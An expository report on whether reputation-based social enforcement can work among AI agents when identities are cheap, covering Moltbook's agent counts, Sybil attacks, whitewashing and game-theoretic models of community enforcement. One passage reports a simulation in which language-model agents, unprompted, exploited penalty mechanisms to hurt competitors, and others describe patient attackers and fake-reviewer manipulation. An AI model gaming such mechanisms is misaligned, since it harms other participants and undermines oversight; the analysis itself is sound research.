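# Social enforcement in networks without reliable identity

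## What social enforcement is and what it needs to know about members

In social enforcement, members of a community control one another's behaviour through reputation, exclusion, withheld cooperation or blame, without a court or an operator deciding the case. Merchants at medieval fairs relied on it, and strangers trading on eBay still do in part. It works only if members can tell one another apart, recognise one another later and impose a penalty that somebody feels. Software agents built on language models now post, trade and delegate work to one another in networks where a new account costs almost nothing, and researchers disagree about whether social enforcement can work there.

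In this report, a member is whatever the network treats as one participant, such as an account, a cryptographic key or an agent. A principal is the person or organisation a member acts for, and who could have to answer for what it does. One principal may have many members.

### Moltbook: 1.5 million agents, 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents posted, commented and voted, and the site gave each a score called karma. It had the visible parts of a reputation system, which is a rule that turns reports of past conduct into a standing that others act on. Within days, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that a misconfigured database let anyone read and change the site's records. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database showed 1.5 million registered agents and roughly 17,000 human owners, or 88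 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast agents could be registered, and a person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request.

Both totals are uncertain. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote, in a post that NDTV quoted, that his agent had just registered 500,000 accounts. If the 1.5 million included those accounts, one researcher's test made up a third of the membership, and the average for everyone else was nearer 59. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents could link to a human operator but did not have to, so the owner records may not cover every agent. One person could presumably also sign up as several owners. The 88:1 ratio is therefore a rough average, and 17,000 people did not necessarily have 88 agents each. Even so, it shows that the number of names on Moltbook was a very poor guide to the number of separate parties behind them.

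Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out from two weeks of posts and comments which accounts belonged together. Four accounts had written 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the total, almost all of them on one day. Where two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which Li reads as one operator's script working through a list. But each account's wording was more varied than the site's baseline, which is evidence against a single operator. Li allows that several operators, or one who varied the style on purpose, could have produced this variety. Even with the comment record, Li could not quite settle whether the four accounts were one party, and an ordinary member deciding whom to believe has much less evidence.

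Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported the sale of the site on 10 March. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook the Reddit style platform built for AI agents*, Vishal Shah of Meta said the attraction was a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry is a form of identity infrastructure, which consists of the registries, credentials and records that tie members to principals or at least limit how many members a principal can have. Knowing an agent's owner would not show who is acting at a given moment. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), with data up to 29 March, could not determine whether any given agent ran by itself or had a person directing it, because Moltbook did not check.

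### The enforcement loop

Social enforcement works as a loop. When a member delivers faulty work, for example, someone observes it, attributes it to that member, records it, and shares the record with others who may deal with the member. Those people respond by paying the member less, refusing to hire them, or warning friends. This reduces what the member stands to gain, so a member who foresees it has a reason to deliver sound work in the first place.

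*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes a similar loop that serves two purposes, prediction and punishment. A seller's ratings on eBay help buyers predict what they will get. A driver's ratings on Uber can also lead to removal from the service. A record may warn others effectively without deterring the person it describes.

The loop stops if any step fails. Observation fails if nobody can check the work. Sharing fails if each member keeps its experience to itself. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes current AI agents this way, saying they have learned to remember but not to pool what they know. The attribution step depends on identity, and the later steps cannot correct a mistake made there. Members may share an accurate record widely and act on it promptly, but this achieves nothing if the record is attached to a name that nobody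 will use again.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) puts the last step in economic terms. An agent weighs its continuation value, the future income its reputation will bring, against what it can gain immediately by cheating. Reputation restrains the agent while the continuation value is larger. If the party behind the agent can cheat and still keep the future income by returning under another name, reputation no longer restrains it.

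### Distinctness, persistence and accountability

Social enforcement depends on three facts about members. Distinctness means that two members are different parties. Persistence means that others recognise the same party later. Accountability means that a sanction reaches someone who minds it.

An invented market of ten agents who buy translations from one another shows how each can fail while the other two hold. An honest job earns the seller 2 units, and a botched job, which skips the work, earns 5. Buyers drop any seller whose reviews are mostly bad, and a seller in good standing can expect 50 more jobs, worth 100 units. Botching one job therefore gains the seller 3 extra units but puts 100 at risk, so sellers do the work.

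- Distinctness fails: one firm owns the seller and six of the other nine agents. The three independent buyers all complain, the firm's six agents all post praise, and the seller keeps its orders. Its name never changed, and the firm would have minded losing the 100. The sanction simply never came.
- Persistence fails: every firm has exactly one agent and every review is honest. The buyers drop the cheat, whose owner closes the account and opens another the next morning. The owner has lost perhaps a day's trade.
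- Accountability fails: every firm has one agent, names are permanent and reviews are honest, but the cheat's owner is leaving the business next week. All nine buyers drop the seller, and nobody loses anything they still wanted.

In the last case, exclusion still protects the buyers from a second botched job, but they can no longer deter the first one.

None of this requires a legal name. A pseudonym, a lasting name that does not reveal its holder, can supply persistence, and a holder who has spent years building one up may mind its loss a great deal. A pseudonym does much less for distinctness, because the same person may hold ten. (Hu and colleagues divide the ground more finely, into eight preconditions of reputation.)

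The basic failures of identity are whitewashing and Sybil attacks. Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many members that appear independent; *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) lists the motives as amplifying influence and evading punishment. The six flattering reviewers above are a small Sybil attack. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found this kind of manipulation on all three blockchains it studied that carry ERC-8004, a public standard for registering and rating AI agents.

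Impersonation means acting under a name that belongs to someone else. The Moltbook leak exposed the login key of every registered agent, including one with a karma score of 502,223, and anyone who copied that key could have posted with that agent's standing.

The owner of a trusted member can also sell it along with its record, or silently replace its language model, instructions or tools while keeping its name. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a service that gets worse overnight under the same listing, and says that no current protocol can detect this. The paper proposes that a change of version should cancel the earlier evidence and require a new check. That helps only if the provider declares the change or someone detects it.

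In whitewashing, an existing party takes a new name. With impersonation, sale and silent alteration, the name stays the same but the party behind it, or at least its behaviour, changes. Both break persistence, but the defences conflict. A network that makes new names hard to obtain discourages whitewashing, but it also gives people more reason to buy or steal established names.

### How much members must know about one another

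Evolutionary theory gives a simple estimate of how much knowledge the loop needs. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes a model of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others and so do not need to meet the same partner twice. When one person helps another, the donor loses c and the recipient gains b. Cooperators help unless they know from the other person's reputation that he or she is a defector, and defectors never help. The probability of knowing someone's reputation is q.

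In a population of cooperators, each member earns b − c per encounter, counting help given and help received. A lone defector pays nothing and collects b whenever the partner has not heard about it, which averages b(1 − q). Cooperation resists the defector if b − c is larger than b(1 − q), and that simplifies to

q > c/b.

With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3, the threshold is 0.3 and cooperators earn 7. If members know the reputations of half the others they meet, a defector earns 5, which is less than a cooperator earns. If they know only a fifth, it earns 8, which is more.

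This is the least demanding version of the condition, under which cooperation survives if everyone already cooperates. A new network may start closer to an even mix of cooperators and defectors, where cooperators also waste help on defectors they have not heard of. Nowak gives a stricter condition for that case, b/c > (2 − q)/q, and with the same numbers q must exceed about 0.46.

Easily replaced names directly lower q. Suppose members know the record behind 60% of the established names they meet, which clears both thresholds. If two-thirds of the defectors they meet are using fresh names, the chance of recognising a defector falls to a third of 60%, or 20%, even though members remember as much as before. The defector then goes back to earning 8. Members could respond by refusing everyone they have not heard of, but this would also shut out honest newcomers.

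The threshold is best read as a necessary condition in an idealised model. It assumes that known reputations are true, but a Sybil attack supplies false ones. It also leaves open how members should judge conduct, for example whether refusing to help a known cheat counts as bad. Later theory addresses this question. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* splits a social norm into an action rule, which prescribes how to treat people of a given reputation, and an assessment rule, which updates reputations after each act. Someone must also monitor members' conduct. Classic models of this kind assume centralised monitoring, which a decentralised network of agents does not have. *Talk Judge Cooperate Gossip Driven Indirect Reciprocity in Self Interested LLM Agents* objects to this assumption.

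### The patient, well-resourced attacker

The translation market deters sellers who want to keep selling translations, but some attackers don't want to. A patient, well-resourced attacker can behave well for months or years, run many members at once, and gain from a single success outside the network. For example, a seller whose standing in the market is worth 100 could translate contracts faultlessly for two years, then change one bank account number and divert a payment of 100,000. Reputation alone would deter this only if good standing were worth more than 100,000, in a market where an honest job earns 2.

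Such an attacker loses little by waiting, since its honest jobs earn 2 each, like anyone else's. A longer record also makes the final act easier, because more people trust the name. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter this attacker as it normally would, because it is using the time to prepare and doesn't want a future in the network for its own sake. Nowak's rule for direct reciprocity, where the same two parties meet repeatedly, depends on that motive. Under the rule, cooperation requires the chance of another encounter to exceed c/b, so a longer shared future makes cheating less attractive.

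An attacker who runs many members weakens the sanction further. If one of twenty well-aged accounts is caught, the other nineteen keep their records unless someone can link them. *Tempting the Agent* mentions that one entity could operate many agents, but it concentrates on the choice to preserve or abandon an existing reputation and leaves multiple identities as an extension, so it analyzes only part of what this attacker can do. A stake, which is money or another asset that a member deposits and forfeits if others show misconduct, adds to what the attacker can lose, but when the prize lies outside the network, the deposit must still be comparable to the prize. The remaining options are to make the prize smaller before anyone can take it, or to penalize the principal through something other than its standing in the market.

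### Four views and four questions

People who study or build such networks hold four broad views. The most hopeful is that strangers can enforce norms on one another through gossip, shared memory and a willingness to withhold help. The second is that reputation fails under any scoring rule if members can freely create new identities. This can lead to the third view, that networks first need an identity system in which trusted issuers check and vouch for members. The registry that Meta described is a step in that direction. It can also lead to the fourth, held by Hu and colleagues, that networks should constrain actions instead of judging members. The disagreement depends on four questions: whether a network can detect false members without an outside authority, how hard it is to fake or replace a good reputation, what patient attackers have achieved, and whether a verified identity leads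 to someone who can be punished.

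## The view that strangers can enforce norms on one another

People who hold this view start from the fact that communities kept order long before anyone issued identity papers. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, points out that for most of human history groups had no central body to enforce their rules, and that firms today still refuse to deal with partners known for breaking contracts. Many early communities were small, though, and their members knew one another. Game theorists have asked how much of that knowledge a community can lose before cooperation stops, and they first concluded that it can lose nearly all of it.

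### Cooperation without recognition

The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, members are paired at random, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators each earn 1, and two defectors each earn 0. If only one member of the pair defects, the defector earns 1 + G and the cooperator loses L. G and L are positive, so a member always earns more in a single round by defecting, whatever the partner does. Members see their partner's action but don't learn their partner's identity.

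*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison 1994) show that members who cannot identify one another can still cooperate by using contagion strategies. Each member cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. The victim cannot find the culprit again, but defects against the next stranger, who then defects against others, until the defection eventually spreads back to the culprit.

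If one of 1,000 members defects and everybody follows this rule, the number of defectors can at most double each round, because each defector meets only one partner. The spread slows once defectors are common, because they often meet each other. The last column of the table assumes that each round produces its average number of new defectors.

| After round | Largest possible number of defectors | Average course |
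|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 121 |
| 9 | 512 | 402 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 643 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 984 |
| 13 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The deterrent effect depends on how much the first defector collects before cooperation collapses. With G = L = 1, the defector earns 2 from each cooperator it meets, or about 19 in total before no cooperators are left. Had it not defected, it would have earned 1 per round and passed that total in round 20, so defecting is a mistake for anyone who expects to stay much longer than 20 rounds. In a population of a million, which is a thousand times larger, the doubling phase lasts about ten rounds longer and the defector collects about 39, so members need to be only twice as patient.

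Economists write this condition with a discount factor δ, the weight a member gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A member cares about roughly 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Contagion supports cooperation among N members if (1 − δ) log N is small.

Under this strategy, a victim who joins in the punishment speeds up a collapse that will hurt the victim too, so whether members want to punish depends on the payoffs. Mistakes can also undermine it. Kandori warned that a little noise "causes complete breakdown of cooperation in the community" and suspected that this was why such norms are rare. Ellison's version of contagion survives a small chance that each member defects by accident in each round, and it remains nearly efficient. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, found that a noise-tolerant form of contagion is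 the best a large community can do if matched partners never settle for an outcome that is worse for both of them. Noise still lowers welfare faster there than between two fixed partners.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves the most general result in favour of the view, a folk theorem for anonymous strangers. A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure if everyone else worked against them. This one covers unequal payoffs, games other than the prisoner's dilemma, and matching in which some members meet more often than others. Members need no records, conversation or shared random signal, because they can pass information by cooperating or defecting in patterns that others read.

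The theorem assumes that the game satisfies full dimensionality, which means roughly that the community can change one member's payoff without having to change another's in step. It also assumes that members are very patient relative to the size of the population, which is fixed, and that every member is rational and everyone else knows it.

### A few members who always defect

Ellison recognized the problem with the last assumption, writing that contagion would not support cooperation if a single player were "crazy" and always defected. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) turned that remark into a theorem that covers every possible strategy.

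In their model, some members are "bad types" who always defect, and the others are rational. Members know how likely each number of bad types is, but not the actual number or who they are. Let U be the average payoff of rational members, where full cooperation would pay 1 and general defection pays 0. In any Nash equilibrium of the anonymous game, meaning any set of strategies from which no member gains by departing alone,

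U ≤ [(1 + G) / min{G, L}] × Δ.

The quantity Δ measures how visible one additional defector would be. A rational member has some probability distribution over the number of bad types among the others. If this member starts to defect in every round, the number of constant defectors goes up by one, and the distribution shifts by one. Δ is the total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of numbers. If Δ goes to zero as the population grows, so does cooperation, however patient the members are.

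When each member is bad with the same independent probability, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of bad types among the others. With 1,000 members, a 1% chance that each is bad, and G = L = 1, that probability is about 0.126, so rational members can average at most 0.25. If the chance rises to 10% in a community of the same size, the limit falls to about 0.08. With a million members and a 1% chance, it is 0.008. Contagion falls far short of these limits because, when members are patient, it requires a community with no bad types. A community of 1,000 members, each with a 1% chance of being bad, has no bad types with a probability of about 1 in 23,000.

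A rational member can always imitate a bad type. Nobody can single out the imitator, so the community reacts as if it contained one more bad type. This reaction deters imitation only if cooperation drops noticeably with each additional defector. If members are to prefer cooperating however many bad types there are, then with G = L = 1 each additional bad type must at least halve the cooperators' payoff, and ten of them leave less than a thousandth of it. A more tolerant community would keep more cooperation with ten bad types, but an eleventh defector would then lose little by joining them. When the community is likely to contain any of many different numbers of bad types, cooperation cannot drop steeply with each additional one, because it would soon be close to zero.

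Uncertainty about the number of bad members undermines cooperation. If everyone knew that exactly ten members were bad, an eleventh defector would be detectable, and Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, but do not prove, that the rest could then cooperate. When new names are easy to create, this uncertainty grows, because an attacker can add as many defecting members as it likes and nobody else knows how many.

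The two economists later generalized the theorem in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020). This version allows the members' types to be correlated, provided the distribution is smooth, meaning that any number of bad types is about as likely as the next number up. A single party running an unpredictable number of defectors can meet that condition, as can many independent cheats. The theorem also applies to harmful cooperation. In a standard model of firms that choose how much to produce, a large anonymous industry cannot sustain a cartel if some firms never collude.

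Communities could respond by splitting into smaller groups. If each member is bad with probability ε and the gains from trade grow in proportion to group size, the best size for an anonymous group using contagion is about 1/ε, or 100 members when ε is 1%. At the same ε, the best size is about 200 when G = L = 1 under the best strategies Sugaya and Wolitzky consider, which they conjecture are attainable. This would explain why people often trust a small circle even when they are patient enough to trust a large one. But a small group must control who joins. If one party can create as many names as it likes, it can take half of the 100 places, and the chance of meeting a bad type in the group is then no longer 1%.

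### What names and gossip restore

The bad-apples theorem depends on anonymity. If members recognise their partners, the simplest remedy is for each member to cooperate with each partner until that partner defects. Bad types then spoil only their own dealings. But any two members of a community of 1,000 meet on average once in 999 rounds, so the threat of losing one partner's cooperation matters only to members who care about outcomes many thousands of rounds ahead.

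Names alone do not let a community avoid this delay by enforcing norms collectively. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, again assume that each member has a small chance of being a bad type. If members cannot talk, cooperation disappears whenever (1 − δ)N grows without limit, that is, when the population far outgrows the number of rounds members care about. Third parties need to learn who defected, but members can tell them only through their actions, and each action, "cooperate" or "defect", carries one bit. Reporting on N members therefore takes on the order of N rounds, which makes the penalty too distant to deter defection.

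Conversation solves the problem if partners exchange blacklists of defectors before each round and then defect against anyone listed. News of an offence spreads by doubling, as in contagion, and reaches everyone within a number of rounds proportional to log N, even if the offender keeps quiet. Unlike contagion, blacklists identify the offender, so the community can punish only that member. Members again need only be patient enough that (1 − δ) log N is small.

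The rule should list only members who defected while their partner cooperated. If it listed everyone who has ever defected, it would include those who defected to punish an offender, and members would stop punishing. A harder problem arises if someone learns that most of the community is bad. Two rational members in such a community meet too rarely to care about each other's future cooperation, and the expectation that others will give up can undo cooperation even where most members are rational. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore construct a more complicated equilibrium, in which members cooperate only after learning through conversation that enough of the others are rational.

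They also show that the number of possible messages must grow exponentially with the population, so the length of a message in bits must grow in proportion to the population. A list with one bit per member, good or bad, takes 125 bytes for 1,000 members and 125 kilobytes for a million. A human trader could not go through a list of a million members before every deal, but two programs can exchange one in a moment. In this respect, AI agents are better suited to social enforcement than the people economists built the model for.

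Two further assumptions are much harder to defend in an open network. First, each player in the model has one permanent identity, so nobody can return under a new name or speak under several names at once. Second, the bad types are, in the authors' words, "uncooperative and selfish, but not malevolent". They use conversation to win cooperation for themselves, and the proof does not cover members who aim to harm others. The model therefore excludes a competitor who fills the blacklists with honest sellers' names and the firm in the translation market that owned six of the reviewers.

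Names do not restore every kind of cooperation either. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) find that a large population with members who never contribute cannot sustain voluntary contributions to something that benefits everyone, even if it can reward contributors with money. Such contributions become possible when the community can penalise non-contributors, which a network limited to praising and paying good members cannot do.

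### Records that are blurred or incomplete

Gossip passes from member to member, but most online communities keep a common record. Kandori had already shown that a community with such a record can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises the labels systematically. A member then needs to know only the partner's label, not the partner's history. The result leaves open who controls the labels and how accurate they are.

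Whether strangers can enforce norms can depend solely on how accurately they observe one another. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) studied communities in which members see only a noisy signal of what others did. They measured the noise with differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists use to protect individuals in a database. Under this standard, changing one member's action can change the probability of any observation only by a factor close to 1, plus a very small constant. For any fixed level of patience, as the signals reveal less about each individual, members end up behaving roughly as they would if they interacted only once. If a site blurs its ratings until they hide each seller's conduct, it also removes the sellers' reason to behave well.

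In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) models records that members can edit. Each transaction produces a signal about what a member did, and the member can disclose or erase it but cannot invent signals. Partners see the disclosed signals but not the total number of transactions, much as Yelp shows a restaurant's ratings but not how many people have eaten there. Pei's results still hold if erasing a signal has a small cost, such as the bribes restaurants sometimes pay customers to remove bad reviews.

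He proves that members who live long enough almost never cooperate, however patient they are. Since a member can always erase the latest signal and keep its present record, its prospects never get worse. Its only reason to cooperate is that a good signal might improve those prospects, and they can improve only so much. Suppose each honest job takes a seller 3 units of effort, and the best possible record is worth 30 units more than an empty one. The seller then has reason to do at most ten honest jobs in its career, so in a career of 1,000 jobs, at least 990 are bad.

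Some cooperation is possible among members with careers of intermediate length. Pei constructs a community of juniors, who have never cooperated, and seniors, who have cooperated at least once. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, while seniors defect against everyone. Juniors accept this because they will soon be seniors. If careers are too long, most members are seniors, and too few juniors remain to make becoming a senior worthwhile. The arrangement also requires that members give up less by cooperating with a defector than by cooperating with a cooperator. In the opposite case, Pei finds no cooperation in any equilibrium that still holds when members' preferences differ slightly and privately.

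This result is bad for software agents, which never have to retire. But it depends on the record leaving out some of what happened. The model would not cover a ledger that listed every completed job, reviewed or not, because buyers could notice that 990 reviews were missing and draw conclusions from that.

Research on eBay that Pei cites suggests that the gap can be very wide in practice. Only 0.07% of reviews there were negative, but a survey found that a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied. Sellers have also biased online ratings through bribes and by harassing critical buyers. eBay's ratings can still be useful, since buyers can compare sellers by how many good reviews they have. But although the reviewers were mostly real customers with real complaints, their reviews left out much of what they knew.

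### AI agents that take part in enforcement

So far the members have been rational players with fixed strategies, but the argument for extending social enforcement to AI agents concerns what designers should build into them. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's theory of social order. The theory focuses on why ordinary members punish at all, because if they reliably punish the same conduct, others will avoid it out of self-interest. It assumes only that members pursue their own interests, so in principle it applies to software as well as to people.

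Members have to agree on what deserves punishment. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, they rely on a "classification institution", which is whatever source a group uses to label conduct as punishable. In a small band, this may be just the group's habits and discussions. Larger and more varied groups disagree more often, so they come to need an identifiable body to settle doubtful cases. That body's rulings can coordinate voluntary punishment only if they are stable, general, clear, neutral and impersonally reasoned.

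On this basis the essay argues against relying only on values that developers fix during training, because norms differ between groups and change over time. Agents need what it calls normative competence, the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. They should also recognise and obey the norms around them and help to enforce them. For instance, an agent that sells translations would notice that buyers had stopped ordering after it used an unlicensed text, work out why, and stop using such texts. It would also refuse to buy from other agents that used unlicensed texts.

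The proposal improves one part of the enforcement loop, since a sanction works better on an agent that understands it. It does not help members attribute conduct to the right agent, and an owner who wants an agent to cheat will not install normative competence. The theory also does not settle why members would take on the burden of punishing others. Humans may have an innate taste for it, groups may punish those who fail to punish, or members may punish to signal that they still support the order. The essay calls this an open question for people, but the developers of agents would have to choose an answer. Strangers would also not be enforcing norms entirely on their own, because the proposal calls for new classification institutions that AI systems can read and that work at their speed and scale.

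An agent with the power to enforce norms can also abuse it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) tests this with language-model agents that compete for rewards in three simulated environments. The experiments address the concern that competition rewards conduct that harms the group, as when marketing agents post misleading content to gain attention. The researchers added mechanisms that detect and penalise violations. Misaligned agents exploited the simple mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, although nobody had trained or prompted them to.

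If a market suspends any seller for a week after three complaints, and complaints are free to make, a seller can use them to remove a rival. The punishments in the theoretical models lack this incentive, because a member who defects against an offender gains no market share. Competing agents can often profit from punishing each other, and the difficulty is then to prevent too much punishment.

The more robust mechanisms in the study estimated each agent's reliability over time and updated the estimate with penalties that escalated when an agent misbehaved repeatedly. Across various populations of agents, these mechanisms resisted exploitation and still penalised violations, at a cost similar to or lower than that of the simpler designs. This is encouraging evidence for the view because the agents were language models rather than idealised players. However, the study used simulations, and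 agents outside a laboratory would have more time to look for weaknesses.

Escalating penalties and reliability estimates both require agents to keep the same name. If the penalty starts at 1 and doubles with each violation, an agent that violates the norm four times under one name receives penalties totaling 15 (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). If it can take a new name after each violation, the total is 4, and the mechanism has to estimate the agent's reliability from scratch each time.

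## The view that free identities defeat reputation

People who hold the second view think free names undermine every scoring rule, not just escalating penalties, so a better rule cannot solve the problem. They rely mainly on three results published between 2001 and 2005, one about members who replace their names and two about parties that hold several names at once.

### Why veterans have to mistreat newcomers

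*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) recounts a 1998 newspaper story about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and she moved to another. After a similar hoax in a group for parents of premature babies, members began checking that newcomers really were parents, and their suspicion put off some genuine newcomers. The paper asks whether a community can avoid harming newcomers in this way.

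Its model again pairs members at random in a prisoner's dilemma, with G = L = 1, so a member who defects against a cooperator earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of members leaves for good and the same number of new members arrives, so the average stay is 1/α rounds. Unlike the anonymous players in the contagion models, everyone can look up the complete and accurate history of every name. But members can drop their names and take new ones at no cost, and nobody can tell them from newcomers.

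If names were permanent, a mild rule would be enough to deter cheating. Members would cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and defect for one round against anyone who broke it. A cheat would gain 1 and then lose 2 in the next round. Even if members make mistakes with a small probability ε, the average payoff stays above 1 − 2ε. With free names, the cheat returns under a new name, and everyone cooperates with it as a newcomer.

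The community could instead punish any defection by having everyone defect forever, but a single mistake would then end cooperation, as Kandori warned about contagion. Friedman and Resnick add that if one malicious act could bring down a social order, somebody would do it for fun. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds does not help a large community, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round and the punishment never stops.

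Treating newcomers worse than veterans deters cheating even when identities are free. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. Players cooperate with each other when both are veterans or both are newcomers. A cheat who takes a new name becomes a newcomer and has to accept the worse treatment again.

To see how often veterans must defect, call that probability q and ignore mistakes. Cheating gains 1. The cheat is still in the community in the next round with probability 1 − α. It then meets a veteran with probability 1 − α, and loses 2 if the veteran defects. With probability α it meets another newcomer, from whom it could have taken an extra 1 if it had still been a veteran. The expected loss is (1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α], and setting this equal to the gain of 1 gives

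q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If a tenth of the members leave each round (α = 0.1), veterans must defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer's expected payoff in its first round is then slightly negative. Each defection gains the veteran 1 and costs the newcomer 2, a net loss of 1. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large community where mistakes are rare but do happen. A community can't reliably limit punishment to newcomers who arrive after a veteran cheated, when a few of them are probably cheats, because it can't distinguish one deliberate defection from the usual accidents. If 100,000 members each make a mistake 1% of the time, about 1,000 accidental defections occur in a normal round, and the number typically varies by 30 or so. One more defection is too small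 a change to detect, much like one additional bad type in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model. A cheat who returns as a newcomer can therefore expect the same reception as any other newcomer.

Veterans must therefore do enough better than newcomers, on average, to make a name worth keeping. Having veterans defect against cooperating newcomers creates that gap with less waste than any other pattern of defection, because part of what the newcomers lose goes to the veterans. For the proof, Friedman and Resnick also assume that members sometimes lose their names by accident, so that the number of new names varies. Without that variation, the community could count the new names and detect that someone had changed names on purpose.

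This falls well short of showing that free names defeat reputation. According to the paper itself, positive reputations alone can sustain "quite a lot" of cooperation. The dues reduce the community's total payoff by about half a unit per newcomer, however long members stay. That is only 0.5% of the total if the average stay is 100 rounds, but 14% if a quarter of the members leave each round. The low figure also depends on the game, in which one defection gains no more than one round of honest cooperation earns.

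Communities had already adopted dues of this kind. On eBay, a seller might wait for a newcomer's check to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. People who traded Magic: The Gathering cards online expected the trader without a reputation to send first and bear the risk.

### How much a probation deters

Dues often take the form of a probation, during which a new name earns little or nothing. Suppose an established name earns 10 per period, a new name earns nothing for its first 12 periods, and the discount factor is 0.95. A member who never cheats can expect future earnings of

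10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 190.

A member who cheats now and returns under a new name earns nothing for 12 periods and 10 per period after that, which is worth 190 × 0.95¹², or about 103. The member therefore loses about 87 by cheating, compared with the full 190 if returning were impossible.

A member who could gain 50 by cheating stays honest whether or not it can return afterward, and one who could gain 150 cheats only if it can return. The patient translator diverts the payment of 100,000 in either case. Preventing members from returning therefore affects only decisions where the gain is between 87 and 190.

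The network could lengthen the probation, but honest newcomers would have to serve it too.

| Probation in periods | Amount a returning cheat forfeits | Share of future earnings an honest newcomer loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 43 | 23% |
| 12 | 87 | 46% |
| 24 | 135 | 71% |
| 60 | 181 | 95% |

A longer probation increases the losses of both returning cheats and honest newcomers, because members cannot tell them apart. Extending it from 12 periods to 60 roughly doubles the deterrent, but leaves an honest newcomer with 5% of what it could have earned, and hardly anyone would join on those terms. No probation, however long, can make a cheat lose more than 190.

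The calculation also assumes that the cheat registers its new name after cheating. If the probation requires only waiting, a party that registered a spare name 12 periods earlier could switch to it immediately and forfeit nothing. One operator could prepare a very large number of names this way. A probation deters such a party only if the party has to do something costly under each name, such as completing real jobs without pay.

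Dues appear even where members keep no records. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) studies members who play in pairs and can leave a partner at any time, so a cheat can always start again with someone new. Everyone follows the same prescribed sequence of moves and leaves a partner who deviates from it. The best such sequence begins with dues in the form of a hazing period, in which both partners do poorly, and then repeats one good outcome forever.

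With the payoffs from Friedman and Resnick's game and a discount factor of 0.95, permanent cooperation is worth 20. If each new pair first defects against each other for one round, a member who later cheats gets 2 immediately and 18.05 from the next partnership. The total is 20.05, slightly more than the value of continuing to cooperate. With two initial rounds of defection, the total falls to 19.15, so cheating is worse than cooperating.

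A new pair loses about 10% of what it could have earned to two rounds of hazing. Over a comparable horizon, in a community where members stay 20 rounds on average, the loss from Friedman and Resnick's dues is less than 3%. Some of the difference arises because hazing comes in whole rounds. The rest arises because both partners lose during hazing, whereas veterans collect part of the dues that newcomers pay. Friedman and Resnick had already pointed out that slow starts are less efficient for this reason. A public record is therefore still useful when names are free, since members can use it to identify veterans.

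### An anonymous name that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to spare newcomers. One is an entry fee, which would make the dues explicit and would waste nothing if the community shared out the proceeds. But members who stayed only briefly would not recover their fee, and members also differ in wealth. In one example, members stay ten rounds on average and a unit of money matters a hundred times as much to the poor as to the rich. Deterring the rich from cheating would take a fee of about 111, but a poor member can earn only about 10 in the whole game, so a fee that high would keep out honest people who are poor.

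They prefer what they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one such name for each "arena", which might be a single support group or all the auctions on a site. Members follow the mild one-round rule with people who have these names and defect against everyone else. Honest members therefore want one, and anyone who uses an ordinary name reveals that they may not intend to keep it.

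The name can remain anonymous because the intermediary certifies it with a blind signature, a cryptographic method. Friedman and Resnick explain it with envelopes and carbon paper. The applicant writes her chosen pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. She now has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. She should wait a random time before using it, because the intermediary could otherwise match new pseudonyms to recent applicants.

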